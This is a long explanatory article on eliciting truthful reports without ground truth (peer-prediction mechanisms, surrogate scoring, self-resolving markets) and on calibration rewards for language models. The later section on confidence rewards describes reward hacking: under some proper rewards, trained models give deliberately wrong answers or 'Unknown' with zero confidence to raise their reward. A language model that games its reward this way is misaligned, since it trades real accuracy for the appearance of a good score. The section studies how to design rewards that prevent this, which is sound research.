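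If y is 0.6, then δ is 0.4, so answering "good" turns the forecast into 1.0 and answering "bad" turns it into 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is higher for whichever number is closer to her own belief about x, which is not always true under the logarithmic rule. The two numbers are equally close when her belief is 0.6, so the other guest's forecast is the threshold for her answer.

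With a shared prior, this threshold always lies between the beliefs a guest would hold after a good stay and after a bad one. A forecast of 0.6 comes from a guest who had a bad stay. Another guest who knew this would put the chance of x being "good" at 0.65 if her own stay was good and at 0.525 if it was bad. The forecast lies between these beliefs because it reflects the first guest's bad stay but not her own stay. A forecast of 0.8 also lies between the corresponding beliefs, so she does not need to know which forecast the site will use.

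| Forecast from another guest | Becomes, if she says "good" or "bad" | Her belief after a good stay | Her belief after a bad stay | Pessimist's belief after a good stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 or 0.2 | 0.650 | 0.525 | 0.585 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 or 0.6 | 0.838 | 0.650 | 0.784 |

The last column shows how a different prior makes the method fail. After a good stay, the pessimist's belief is below the threshold in both rows. When the forecast is 0.6, his belief of 0.585 is closer to 0.2 (0.385 away) than to 1.0 (0.415 away), so he says "bad". He also says "bad" when the forecast is 0.8, and he expects to gain about 0.016 overall from lying.

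More generally, a guest prefers to say "good" exactly when her stay leaves her more confident in the hotel than the others were before their stays. If the others think 62.5% of hotels are well run, she always tells the truth when her own estimate before her stay is between 48% and 89%. That range includes the optimist but not the pessimist. The 1/prior rule gives the same range when it uses the others' prior.

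The method is called "robust" because it works for any group of three or more and its payments are always finite, not because it allows reporters to have different priors. Each payment lies between 0 and 2, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 can make Prelec's score infinitely negative. A site can also pay guests in groups of three and publish each group's answers immediately.

Uninformative equilibria remain, but Witkowski and Parkes show how to make them less attractive. With four or more reporters and a fixed budget, the designer leaves one reporter out at random, pays the others by the formula, and gives that reporter whatever remains of the budget. The group then receives the same total regardless of what its members report, so they cannot raise their average pay by colluding.

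### Asking for a forecast before and after

A site that sees only the optimist's forecast of 0.72 after a bad stay and the pessimist's 0.73 after a good one cannot tell which guest was pleased. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes solve this problem by asking each guest for a forecast before her stay as well. The optimist's forecast falls from 0.84 to 0.72, while the pessimist's rises from 0.67 to 0.73. The site records a rise as "good" and a fall as "bad", and pays each guest

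S(forecast before, x) + S(forecast after, x),

where x is the answer it has inferred for another guest in the same way. Both terms are proper scores for an event that the guest cannot influence, so truthful forecasts are best for her whatever her prior. The answer that the site infers for her does not affect her own pay.

The method requires that every guest's forecasts move in the expected direction:

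forecast after a good stay > forecast before > forecast after a bad stay.

This holds for anyone who thinks that some hotels please more guests than others and that all guests at a given hotel have the same, independent chance of a good stay. It can fail for a guest who thinks she got the only renovated room. A good stay might then lower her forecast for other guests, and the site would record her stay as bad.

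Guests' priors may otherwise differ by any amount, and guests don't need to know each other's priors. Each guest only has to expect the others to be truthful and their forecasts to move in the right direction. Of the four designs, this one best deserves to be called robust to differing priors.

However, the payments give a guest only a weak reason to think about her stay. If she has the site's prior, she expects thinking about it to raise the score of her second forecast by just 0.0075. If she doesn't think about it and changes her forecast from 0.75 to 0.76, she expects to lose only 0.0001 compared with repeating 0.75, but the site records a good stay. The site can strengthen the incentive by scaling up all the payments. Lying brings no gain here, so there is none to scale up with them.

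Witkowski and Parkes also give a version that replaces the second forecast with a simple answer. The site combines the guest's first forecast y with her later answer a, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and pays her

S((1 − h) · y + h · a, x).

The weight h must be positive, different from 1, and at most twice the difference between the reporter's forecasts after a good stay and after a bad one. With h = 0.2, the optimist's first forecast of 0.84 becomes 0.88 if she reports "good" and 0.68 if she reports "bad". After a bad stay she believes 0.72, which is closer to 0.68, so she reports truthfully. The pessimist's first forecast of 0.67 becomes 0.74 or 0.54. After a good stay he believes 0.73, which is closer to 0.74, so he also reports truthfully.

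To choose h, the site has to know the least that a stay could change its guests' beliefs. A guest who is 99% sure that the hotel is well run would forecast 0.90 after a good stay and 0.88 after a bad one. An h of 0.2 is too large for her, because even after a bad stay, her forecast of 0.88 is closer to the 0.92 she gets by saying "good" than to the 0.72 she gets by saying "bad". The version with two forecasts does not have this problem.

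### What it costs to ask first

Both versions require the designer to reach reporters before they observe anything. A booking site can ask when the guest reserves a room, and a conference can ask reviewers for a forecast after they see a paper's title and abstract. An opinion poll cannot do this, because respondents already hold their opinions when the pollster contacts them. Asking for both forecasts afterwards fails, as with the product reviews, because a disappointed guest could invent the first one.

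Answering the first question also takes the reporter time. Miller and colleagues suggested asking reporters for their whole prior, which requires three probabilities and an answer if there are two kinds of hotel, and five probabilities and an answer if there are three. Witkowski and Parkes ask for only two forecasts, or one forecast and an answer, depending on the method. They suggest collecting the forecast on a scale from 0 to 10, like an ordinary online rating.

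In some tasks, the designer may be able to drop the first question. If workers choose the better of two sets of tags for an image, a worker who hasn't seen the tags has no reason to expect others to prefer either set. Her first forecast should be 0.5, so the designer can assume it. Witkowski and Parkes expect this to give strict incentives when workers report only their answer, but leave the design to future work.

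### Scoring against a later forecast

The methods so far collect opinions or experiences that only the reporter knows. Other questions have a correct answer that people may never learn, such as whether a policy reduced unemployment. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose asking people for the probability that the answer is yes and scoring each forecast against a later one.

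Reporters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. Let r be the final forecast, q a reporter's own forecast and q₀ the one just before hers. She receives

r · ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

This is how much she would expect the logarithmic score to improve if the true probability were r. The last k reporters receive a flat fee instead, so the formula only compares a forecast with one made at least k steps later. The designer can also run the scheme as a market in contracts that each pay r at the close instead of 1 or 0.

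A reporter does best to state the value she expects r to have. If she reports truthfully and later reporters believe her, that value is her own probability. They share her prior and will know everything she knows and more, so she has no reason to expect their probabilities to be higher or lower than hers.

But she may be able to gain by misleading them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a reporter whose evidence will lead her to a probability of either 0.49 or 0.99, followed by a reporter who knows almost nothing. If she believes 0.49, an honest forecast gets a logarithmic score of about −0.69. If she reports 0.99 instead, the next reporter believes her and reports about 0.99 too. Her score is then about −0.06, because matching forecasts score higher near certainty than near an even chance.

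This temptation fades as more reporters come between her and the close, because their evidence outweighs her false report. The bound depends on two properties of the evidence. Let η be the smallest probability of any signal under either answer. Let β measure how much the signals under "yes" overlap with those under "no":

β = sum over signals of √(P(signal | yes) · P(signal | no)).

An uninformative signal has β = 1, and better evidence has a lower β. If η and β describe the worst evidence that any reporter might have, and k reporters follow her, a false report can shift her expectation of r away from her true belief by at most

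Δ = ¼ · ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) · βᵏ.

If the forecast before hers was 0.5, her gain from misreporting is then at most

Δ · ln((1 − η + Δ) / (η − Δ)).

Truthful reporting is therefore an ε-equilibrium once k is large enough to bring this below ε. Srinivasan and colleagues also give a value of k above which a reporter gains nothing by lying. This threshold depends on how far apart the reporter's signals are, because later reporters will believe a lie only if it is a forecast that another signal would have produced. The table applies these results to signals that are right 70% or 90% of the time.

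| Accuracy of each signal | β | k for a gain of at most 0.01 | k for a gain of at most 0.001 | k for no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.917 | 44 | 69 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.600 | 13 | 17 | 6 |

For comparison, a truthful reporter who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 expects to earn 0.082. The designer can cut the possible gain to a tenth by adding only 25 reporters if the signals are the weaker ones, or 4 if they are the stronger ones. But the last k reporters get their fee whatever they say, so a designer who has to use k = 44 pays 44 people who have no financial reason to think carefully. If she knows what signals the reporters can have, k = 6 is enough.

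The market also gives reporters little reason to collude on a fixed answer. If everyone repeats the same forecast, q equals q₀ and everyone after the first reporter earns zero from the formula. Truthful reporters with useful evidence expect to earn more.

The proofs assume that all reporters share a prior and know that they do, and that their signals are independent given the true answer. If reporters disagree only about the starting probability, this may do little harm when k is large. Suppose everyone else starts at 0.5 and a sceptic starts at 0.2, but all agree that each signal is right 70% of the time. A favourable signal raises the sceptic's probability to 0.37. If 44 more reporters follow, their combined evidence will usually bring the final forecast close to the truth, whatever probability they started from. She therefore expects the final forecast to average within 0.02 of her own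 0.37, which makes an honest forecast close to her best report.

Disagreement about the evidence itself is more serious. If a reporter thinks that all the others rely on the same flawed study, she expects later reporters to become more confident without becoming more accurate. Her best report is then the conclusion she expects them to reach, and adding reporters makes the problem worse.

Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments with this market and call empirical tests the most important next step. They say that earlier tests of payments without ground truth had mixed results, and that success depended on details such as whether reporters could settle on an uninformative equilibrium.

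## Learning the prior from repeated tasks

A site whose guests rate many hotels can compare ratings across hotels as well as within one. The two guests who had opposite stays in different cities held the same belief about a peer at their own hotel, so no payment based on one hotel's ratings could keep both of them truthful. Ratings of other hotels help because they show that 83% of all stays are good in one city and 64% in the other.

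In 2016, Shnayder and others proposed a payment rule based on this idea, the *correlated agreement mechanism*. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* restates it for two reporters and two tasks. In the hotel example, a guest earns 1 if a peer's report on the same hotel matches hers and −1 if it does not. The site then scores her report the same way against a report on a different hotel and subtracts the result. Let b be her probability that the peer's report on her own hotel is "good", and m her probability that the report on the other hotel is "good". Saying "good" earns her 2(b − m) on average and saying "bad" earns the negative of that, so she says "good" when b is above m.

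The threshold m is the guest's own base rate, which the site doesn't need to know. The optimist thinks 86% of hotels are well run, which gives her an m of 0.84. After a bad stay her b is 0.72, which is below m, so she says "bad". The pessimist has an m of 0.67, and after a good stay his b is 0.73, so he says "good". The same payments keep both truthful, and anyone else who thinks one good stay at a hotel makes another there more likely. If everyone gives the same answer, the two comparisons cancel and nobody earns anything.

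With more than two possible answers, the designer has to know, for each pair, whether seeing one makes a peer more or less likely to see the other. She cannot distinguish two answers that have the same pattern of correlations. For example, if four-star and five-star experiences both make a peer's four-star and five-star reports more likely and all others less likely, reporting four stars always earns the same amount as reporting five.

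### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

Correlated agreement collects answers, not probabilities, and its payments do not measure accuracy. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, ask for probabilities and treat a peer's answer as a noisy copy of the outcome. Suppose the peer misses a true "yes" with probability e₁ and gives a false "yes" with probability e₀. The designer wants payments R(p, 1) and R(p, 0), for a forecast p when the peer says "yes" or "no", that average out to the score S that the true outcome would have given:

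(1 − e₁) · R(p, 1) + e₁ · R(p, 0) = S(p, 1)

e₀ · R(p, 1) + (1 − e₀) · R(p, 0) = S(p, 0)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − e₀ and the lower one by e₁, then subtracting, eliminates R(p, 0). Eliminating R(p, 1) works the same way. The solution is

R(p, 1) = [(1 − e₀) · S(p, 1) − e₁ · S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

R(p, 0) = [(1 − e₁) · S(p, 0) − e₀ · S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

Let e₁ be 0.1 and e₀ be 0.2. Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. The corrected payments for the same forecast are 0.967 when the peer says "yes" and 0.396 when the peer says "no". If the event happens, the peer says "yes" 90% of the time and the payment averages 0.91. If it does not happen, the peer says "yes" 20% of the time and the payment averages 0.51. Without the correction, an analyst would do best to forecast the peer's answer instead of the event, so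 she would report 0.865 when she believed 0.95, and 0.27 when she believed 0.1.

An analyst's best report under the corrected payments is

(her probability that the peer says "yes" − e₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀),

which equals her belief about the event if she agrees with the designer about the error rates. Her prior for the event can be anything. Suppose the site asks guests for the probability that their hotel is well run, and scores it against another guest's honest rating. The error rates are then 0.1 and 0.5. The optimist still believes 0.55 after her bad stay, the pessimist believes 0.58 after his good one, and each does best to report exactly that. Disagreement about the error rates does cause misreporting. In the first example, an analyst who believes 0.7 but thinks the peer's error rates are 0.2 and 0.3 does best to report 0.64.

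The correction makes payments noisier because it divides the gap between the two payments by 1 − e₁ − e₀. For an analyst who believes and reports 0.7, the variance of the payment is about twice what it would be with the true outcome if the error rates are 0.1 and 0.2, and about 30 times if both are 0.4. If the two rates add up to 1, the peer's answer contains no information and the designer pays nothing.

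### Estimating the error rates from agreement

The designer does not know the error rates in advance, but she can estimate them from how often peers agree. Liu and colleagues turn each peer's forecast into an answer by a random draw, so that a forecast of 0.8 becomes "yes" 80% of the time. Over many tasks, the designer counts how often one, two and three randomly chosen peers say "yes". If π is the share of tasks whose true answer is "yes", these frequencies should be

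one peer: π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀

two peers: π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²

three peers: π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The squares and cubes are correct only if peers make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose the frequencies are 0.41, 0.271 and 0.2243. Solving the equations shows that peers say "yes" to 90% of the tasks with one true answer and 20% of the tasks with the other. But the equations can't distinguish a case where 30% of the true answers are "yes" and peers recognise 90% of them from one where 70% are "yes" and peers recognise only 20% of them. Liu and colleagues prove that counting agreement among four or more peers adds no information.

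The designer therefore also needs to know whether more than half of the true answers are "yes". Liu and colleagues think this is usually easy to find out. For example, someone who asks which of a journal's studies will replicate may know that more than half will, without knowing the replication rate. The method fails if exactly half of the true answers are "yes", because both solutions then fit what the designer knows.

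If the designer gets this bit wrong, she scores every forecast as if the opposite had happened, and an analyst who believes 0.7 does best to report 0.3. A reporter who only thinks the bit is wrong has the same incentive. The pessimist thinks 43% of hotels are well run, while the site assumes more than half are. If he expects the ratings to match his belief, he also expects the site to swap the two rates, so he reports 0.42 instead of 0.58.

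The site could avoid this by assuming that well-run hotels please more guests than other hotels do, which settles the question for any prior. But it would then lose its protection against peers who all reverse their answers. Liu and colleagues want that protection because they aim for *dominant* truthfulness, meaning that telling the truth is a reporter's best choice whatever the others do. Their result requires each reporter to use the same strategy on every task, and telling the truth is strictly best only if the peers' reports contain some information.

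Liu and Chen prove that strict dominance is impossible if strategies can vary from task to task. Two reporters with opposite signals might then face identical reports from everyone else. For truth-telling to be strictly better for both, "yes" would have to pay more than "no" for one reporter and less for the other, but the formula pays both the same amount for the same report.

With finite data, the estimated rates are slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues bound the error by a term that shrinks with the number of reporters, plus one that shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. They state that truthful reporting is strictly best once there are enough reporters and tasks. The best-report formula above suggests that the best report is only close to the truth. If the designer's estimates are 0.12 and 0.18 instead of 0.1 and 0.2, an analyst who knows this and believes 0.7 does best to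 report 0.73. She will rarely know which way the estimates err, so this probably does little harm.

### Tests on human forecasts

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 14 datasets of human judgements. Seven came from two forecasting projects, mainly about geopolitics, and seven from MIT studies on subjects such as state capitals and art prices. Each had 50 to 122 questions and between 20 and 3,086 participants. Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, the correlation between participants' surrogate scores and their true scores was above 0.8 in nine datasets. The next best method, which scores forecasts against an adjusted average of everyone's forecasts, reached that level in at most six. Liu and colleagues caution that the rival methods were designed for other purposes.

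The surrogate scores were less accurate for poor forecasters. For each extra point of true Brier loss, the surrogate loss rose by only about 0.79 points. Shared mistakes would explain this, since a forecaster who makes the same mistakes as her peers loses little when the designer scores her against them.

Liu and Chen's earlier version of the work compares real and estimated error rates for the seven MIT datasets. The last two columns below show the results of the best-report formula for someone who knows the real rates.

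| Questions | Real rates (e₁, e₀) | Estimated rates | Best report if she believes 0.1 | Best report if she believes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, study 1a | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| State capitals, study 1b | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| State capitals, study 1c | 0.49, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
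| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Art prices, study 4a | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Art prices, study 4b | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

In the general-knowledge study, peers said "yes" to 51% of the true statements and 45% of the false ones, so their answers barely distinguished the two. The method estimated their accuracy to be much higher, probably because it counts agreement as accuracy and people shared misconceptions. Someone paid on these estimates would do best to report a probability near 0.5, whatever she believed. Liu and Chen nevertheless describe the estimates for this study as reasonable. The estimated Brier scores had a mean squared error of at most 0.02 in every study, smaller than the error of the estimated 1/prior scores for yes-or-no answers. All these tests apply the formula to existing answers, so they measure how well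 it recovers accuracy, not how people would respond to being paid by it.

### Shrinking the margin as reports come in

Han and colleagues prove in their margin theorem that a designer who is unsure of the reporters' beliefs has to pay extra to keep them truthful. Their algorithm reduces this extra pay over repeated tasks as the designer learns those beliefs from the reports.

The designer first buys the correct answers to some tasks from an expert. She pays each labeller a fixed sum for matching the expert, and uses the reports to estimate how likely a labeller's peer is to report each label. After that she needs no more correct answers. She divides the remaining tasks into *epochs*, each with as many tasks as came before it. At the start of each epoch, she updates the estimates using all past reports, calculates how far off they could be, and sets a margin large enough to cover that error.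 The payments then stay fixed until the next epoch. The possible error and the margin both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of reports.

Even paying labellers for matching the correct answers can fail to make them truthful if one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 95% of images show cats, the rest show tigers, and labellers are right 90% of the time. When an image looks like a tiger to a labeller, the probability that it shows a cat is still 0.68, so she reports "cat". Han and colleagues rule this out by assuming that labellers are accurate enough for the mix of labels. With two labels and 90% accuracy, the assumption holds as long as neither label is more than nine times as common as the other.

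The designer estimates beliefs from labellers' reports, so false reports corrupt the estimates. In the earlier example with equally many cats and tigers, a labeller who sees a tiger expects an honest peer to agree with probability 0.82. If every labeller skipped one image in five and reported "cat" for it, a report of "tiger" would match the peer's only 66% of the time. The estimate would be off by 0.16, more than 0.12, the largest error that any margin could guarantee against in that example. Collecting more of these reports would not help, because the algorithm would shrink its margin around the wrong number. The payments must therefore keep labellers truthful in every epoch, including the early ones.

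Han and colleagues measure the cost as *regret*, the total paid above the labellers' cost of looking. For N labellers and T tasks, they prove that with high probability the labellers stay truthful throughout and the expected regret is of order N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The extra pay per report is roughly proportional to the margin, which is of order 1/√t after t tasks, and summing this over T tasks gives √T. With a hundred times as many tasks, the average overpayment per report therefore falls to about a tenth.

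They also prove that no algorithm that keeps labellers truthful with high probability can improve on this order in the worst case. The proof constructs two situations that produce nearly the same reports but need different payments. Payments close to the minimum for one would fail to keep labellers truthful in the other, and the designer needs many reports to tell the two situations apart.

In Han and colleagues' simulation, three labellers with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% sort a million images into three equally common classes. Looking at an image costs a labeller 0.3, and a correct answer costs the designer 3. In all 1,000 runs, truthful reporting paid at least 0.074 more than any alternative. But the researchers programmed the labellers to be truthful and then calculated whether lying would have paid. They also gave the algorithm the true values of some constants it needs, such as how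 often the rarest label is observed. A designer starting with no knowledge would have to guess these values.

The phase with correct answers lasted about 100,000 images. Those answers cost about 300,000, a third of the cost of the labellers' effort over the full million images. According to the formula for its length, this phase would be only slightly longer for a billion images, but a project with 50,000 images would end before the phase was over.

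### Reporters who look ahead, and skills that change

Han and colleagues assume that labellers are *myopic*, caring only about their pay for the current task. A labeller who looks ahead can gain by appearing less accurate, because her past reports help set her future payments. For example, a 90%-accurate labeller might reverse about 22% of her answers on cats and tigers. Her agreement with an honest peer then falls from 82% to 68%, and the lowest payment for agreement rises from 0.156 to 0.278. If she works honestly after that, she earns 0.178 per image instead of 0.1. Ignoring the margins, the false answers cost her about 0.044 per image, and the higher payments earn her an extra 0.078 per image over an epoch as long as everything before it.

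Surrogate scoring avoids this problem because the designer uses only other people's reports to estimate the error rates that apply to a reporter. The adaptive algorithm would have difficulty doing the same, because it has to estimate the probability of a peer's observation given a particular labeller's own.

Both methods also assume that reporters' skills are stable. Han and colleagues note that the margin protects against changes in skill as well as errors in the estimates. That protection weakens as the margin shrinks, so the method tolerates the least change in the last and longest epoch. A designer who expects skills to change can keep the margin wide, but then the overpayment per report stops falling and total overpayment grows in proportion to the number of tasks. For surrogate scores, a mixture of easy and hard questions causes a similar problem, because peers tend to make mistakes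 on the same questions, which makes their errors look correlated.

The designer may not need the initial correct answers if her first estimate of the labellers' beliefs is already within the tolerance of some margin rule. Han and colleagues note that such an estimate is enough to keep labellers truthful while she improves it.

### What repeated tasks cannot reveal

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* characterises what these methods can achieve when the designer pays separately for each report. With a single task, one power diagram (the division of beliefs into cells that a payment rule produces) has to work for every prior the designer considers possible. With several tasks, the diagram can change with the overall frequency of peers' reports, so it only has to separate the signals among priors that imply the same frequency. For hotels, the base rate always lies between a guest's beliefs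 after a bad stay and after a good one. A payment that uses one extra report can set the threshold at the base rate, but more complicated adjustments require more tasks.

A designer who considers both explanations possible cannot distinguish honest reports from reversed ones, however many tasks she observes. Suppose reversing one reporter's answers in one possible world produces exactly the reports that honesty would produce in a second. Under any payment rule, reversed answers in the first world then earn what honest answers earn in the second. The same holds with the two worlds exchanged, so honesty cannot pay strictly more than reversal in both. This is why surrogate scoring needs its extra bit. In mechanisms that assume nothing about the labels, consistently swapping them pays as much as telling the truth.

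A designer is also limited in which questions she can ask. If she will observe a project's profit, she can pay an analyst to state its expected value truthfully. Suppose instead that she sees only the reports of two analysts, whose evidence is independent once the profit is fixed, and doesn't know how good their evidence is. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* proves that if three or more profits are possible and she pays for each report separately, she cannot elicit the expected value by asking for it alone. She has to ask for the whole probability distribution and calculate the expected value herself.

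Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give a mechanism that elicits such distributions, but the designer must know the prior for the outcome. They conclude that, in their setting, it works whenever any mechanism could. Surrogate scoring needs only one bit of information about the prior, but it requires at least three peers' answers to the same question, because two would give only two equations for three unknowns.

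## Training and testing models when answers can be checked

The methods in the last section are for designers who don't have the correct answers. People who train machine-learning models often have them, such as the diagnoses for a set of scans or the solutions to mathematics problems. They can then train and test the model with an ordinary proper scoring rule, without knowing what probabilities the model started with. But the rule doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best possible result, or that events will be as common when the model is used as they were in the training data.

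### Why the starting probabilities do not matter

Suppose a model takes a scan x and outputs a probability p that the patient has a disease. Training adjusts the model to raise its average score on scans with known diagnoses. Let q(x) be the share of patients with the disease among training cases that look like x. The average score on those cases equals the analyst's expected score from the first section, with q(x) in place of her belief. Under a strictly proper rule, this average is highest at p = q(x), so the best possible model outputs the posterior for the population that supplied the data.

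Most such models compute log-odds and convert them to a probability, p. Under the logarithmic rule, the average score changes with the log-odds at a rate of q − p. If 70% of similar cases have the disease, q is 0.7. Training then raises p if the model starts at 0.2, where the rate is 0.5, and lowers it if the model starts at 0.9, where the rate is −0.2. The rate is zero only when p is 0.7.

Training can still fall short of this optimum. The model may be too simple to tell two kinds of scan apart, or so flexible that it memorises the diagnoses in a small dataset and outputs probabilities near 0 or 1. It can also learn too slowly. Under the Brier rule the force is 2p(1 − p)(q − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If a model outputs 0.99 when the right probability is 0.7, the force is about 50 times weaker than under the logarithmic rule.

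*Reinforcement learning* is an alternative in which the model tries an output and receives a reward for it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends it when the designer sees only the result of the action taken, such as whether a message went to the right office. If she knows the correct label, training directly on the score leads to the same optimum without the noise from sampling actions.

### Rewarding a language model for its stated confidence

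Developers commonly train language models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model loses nothing by guessing, and its stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Adding a proper score for the confidence could address this, but it creates a new problem because the model also chooses the answer. The model can get a perfect confidence score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

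Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the two rewards together. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), uses

reward = c − (q − c)².

A model that states confidence q receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence p, and that expected reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

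The convex function G from the first section shows which other rewards have this property. G(p) is the highest expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct, and its slope is the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one at confidence p. An analyst forecasting a project cannot change its chance of success, so a downward slope in G doesn't affect her incentives. A model can choose among answers with different values of p, so G must never fall as p rises. Because G is convex, the designer only has to check its slope near p = 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proper reward has this property if and only if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence.

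The logarithmic rule fails the test because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it. With a bonus of 1, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues tested several rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the table gives the model's accuracy on a version with some of the paragraphs removed.

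| Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Deliberate error pays if the chance of being right is below | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Never pays | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | Never pays | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| −(1 − q)² | −q² | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

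As the theory predicts, the relative loss of accuracy is largest on hard questions, because the model's chance of answering them correctly is low. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

But a reward that favours errors does not always produce them. Doubling the Brier term had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to zero on another. Damani and colleagues found that, with the logarithmic version, the model gave an invalid answer nearly every time on a toy prediction task but reached 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model happens to produce, so it may never find an error that would raise the reward.

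### How well the rewards work

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer so that some questions were much harder than others. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The table compares RLCR with a correctness reward alone, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

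| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error, six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, with accuracy almost unchanged at 73%. On HotpotQA, RLCR also reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

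RLCR also prompts the model to write about its uncertainty before it states a confidence. This helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.09 without the written analysis, while the model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.34 even when prompted to write one.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) instead prevents deliberate errors by having the model answer first, then rewarding only the confidence it states for that fixed answer. Training therefore does not reward bad answers, so the logarithmic rule is safe to use, with confidences kept slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this training reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A simple classifier applied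 to the model's internal state had equally low calibration error, but the trained model was better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

Calibration error is not a proper score, so it should be used with a second measure. A model that gets 63% of its answers right and states 63% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

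Strictly proper rewards all produce the same confidences at the optimum, but Tan and colleagues find that training does not always reach it, so the choice of reward still affects the result. They compare proper rewards that differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The models trained with a lighter penalty for overconfidence generally ended up more overconfident.

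Other recent work changes what the reward compares. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model answer each question several times and uses the success rate to build a target for its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of possible answers.

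### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

The RLCR model's average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar data combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it answered 12.1% of the questions correctly and had an error of 0.34. Because so few answers were right, most of that error must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA it answered 91.3% correctly and had an error of 0.30, most of which must be underconfidence because so few answers were wrong.

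The model correctly answers about 44% of questions like those in its training data, and its confidence on unfamiliar questions seems to have stayed too close to that rate. This is what we would expect from a proper reward, which teaches the model how often its answers to the training questions are right. The model trained only for correctness had a low error of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but Damani and colleagues attribute this to luck, because that model states 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset and CommonsenseQA happens to be easy.

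Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results are also uneven. After training on TriviaQA, their model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions, but on CommonsenseQA it was 0.29, about the same as before training.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A simpler version of this problem has an exact solution. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, then uses it in a clinic where 10% of patients are sick. When the model outputs 0.8, the patient's probability of being sick is about 0.31.

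By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more common such a scan is among sick patients than among healthy ones. The base-rate odds in training were 1, so an output of 0.8, or odds of 4, means that the scan is four times as common among the sick. In the clinic the base-rate odds are 1/9, so the odds of disease are 4/9 and the probability is 0.31. In general,

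corrected odds = model's odds × (clinic's base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

The training base rate thus plays the same role as the prior of the analyst in the first section, who updated correctly from a wrong starting point.

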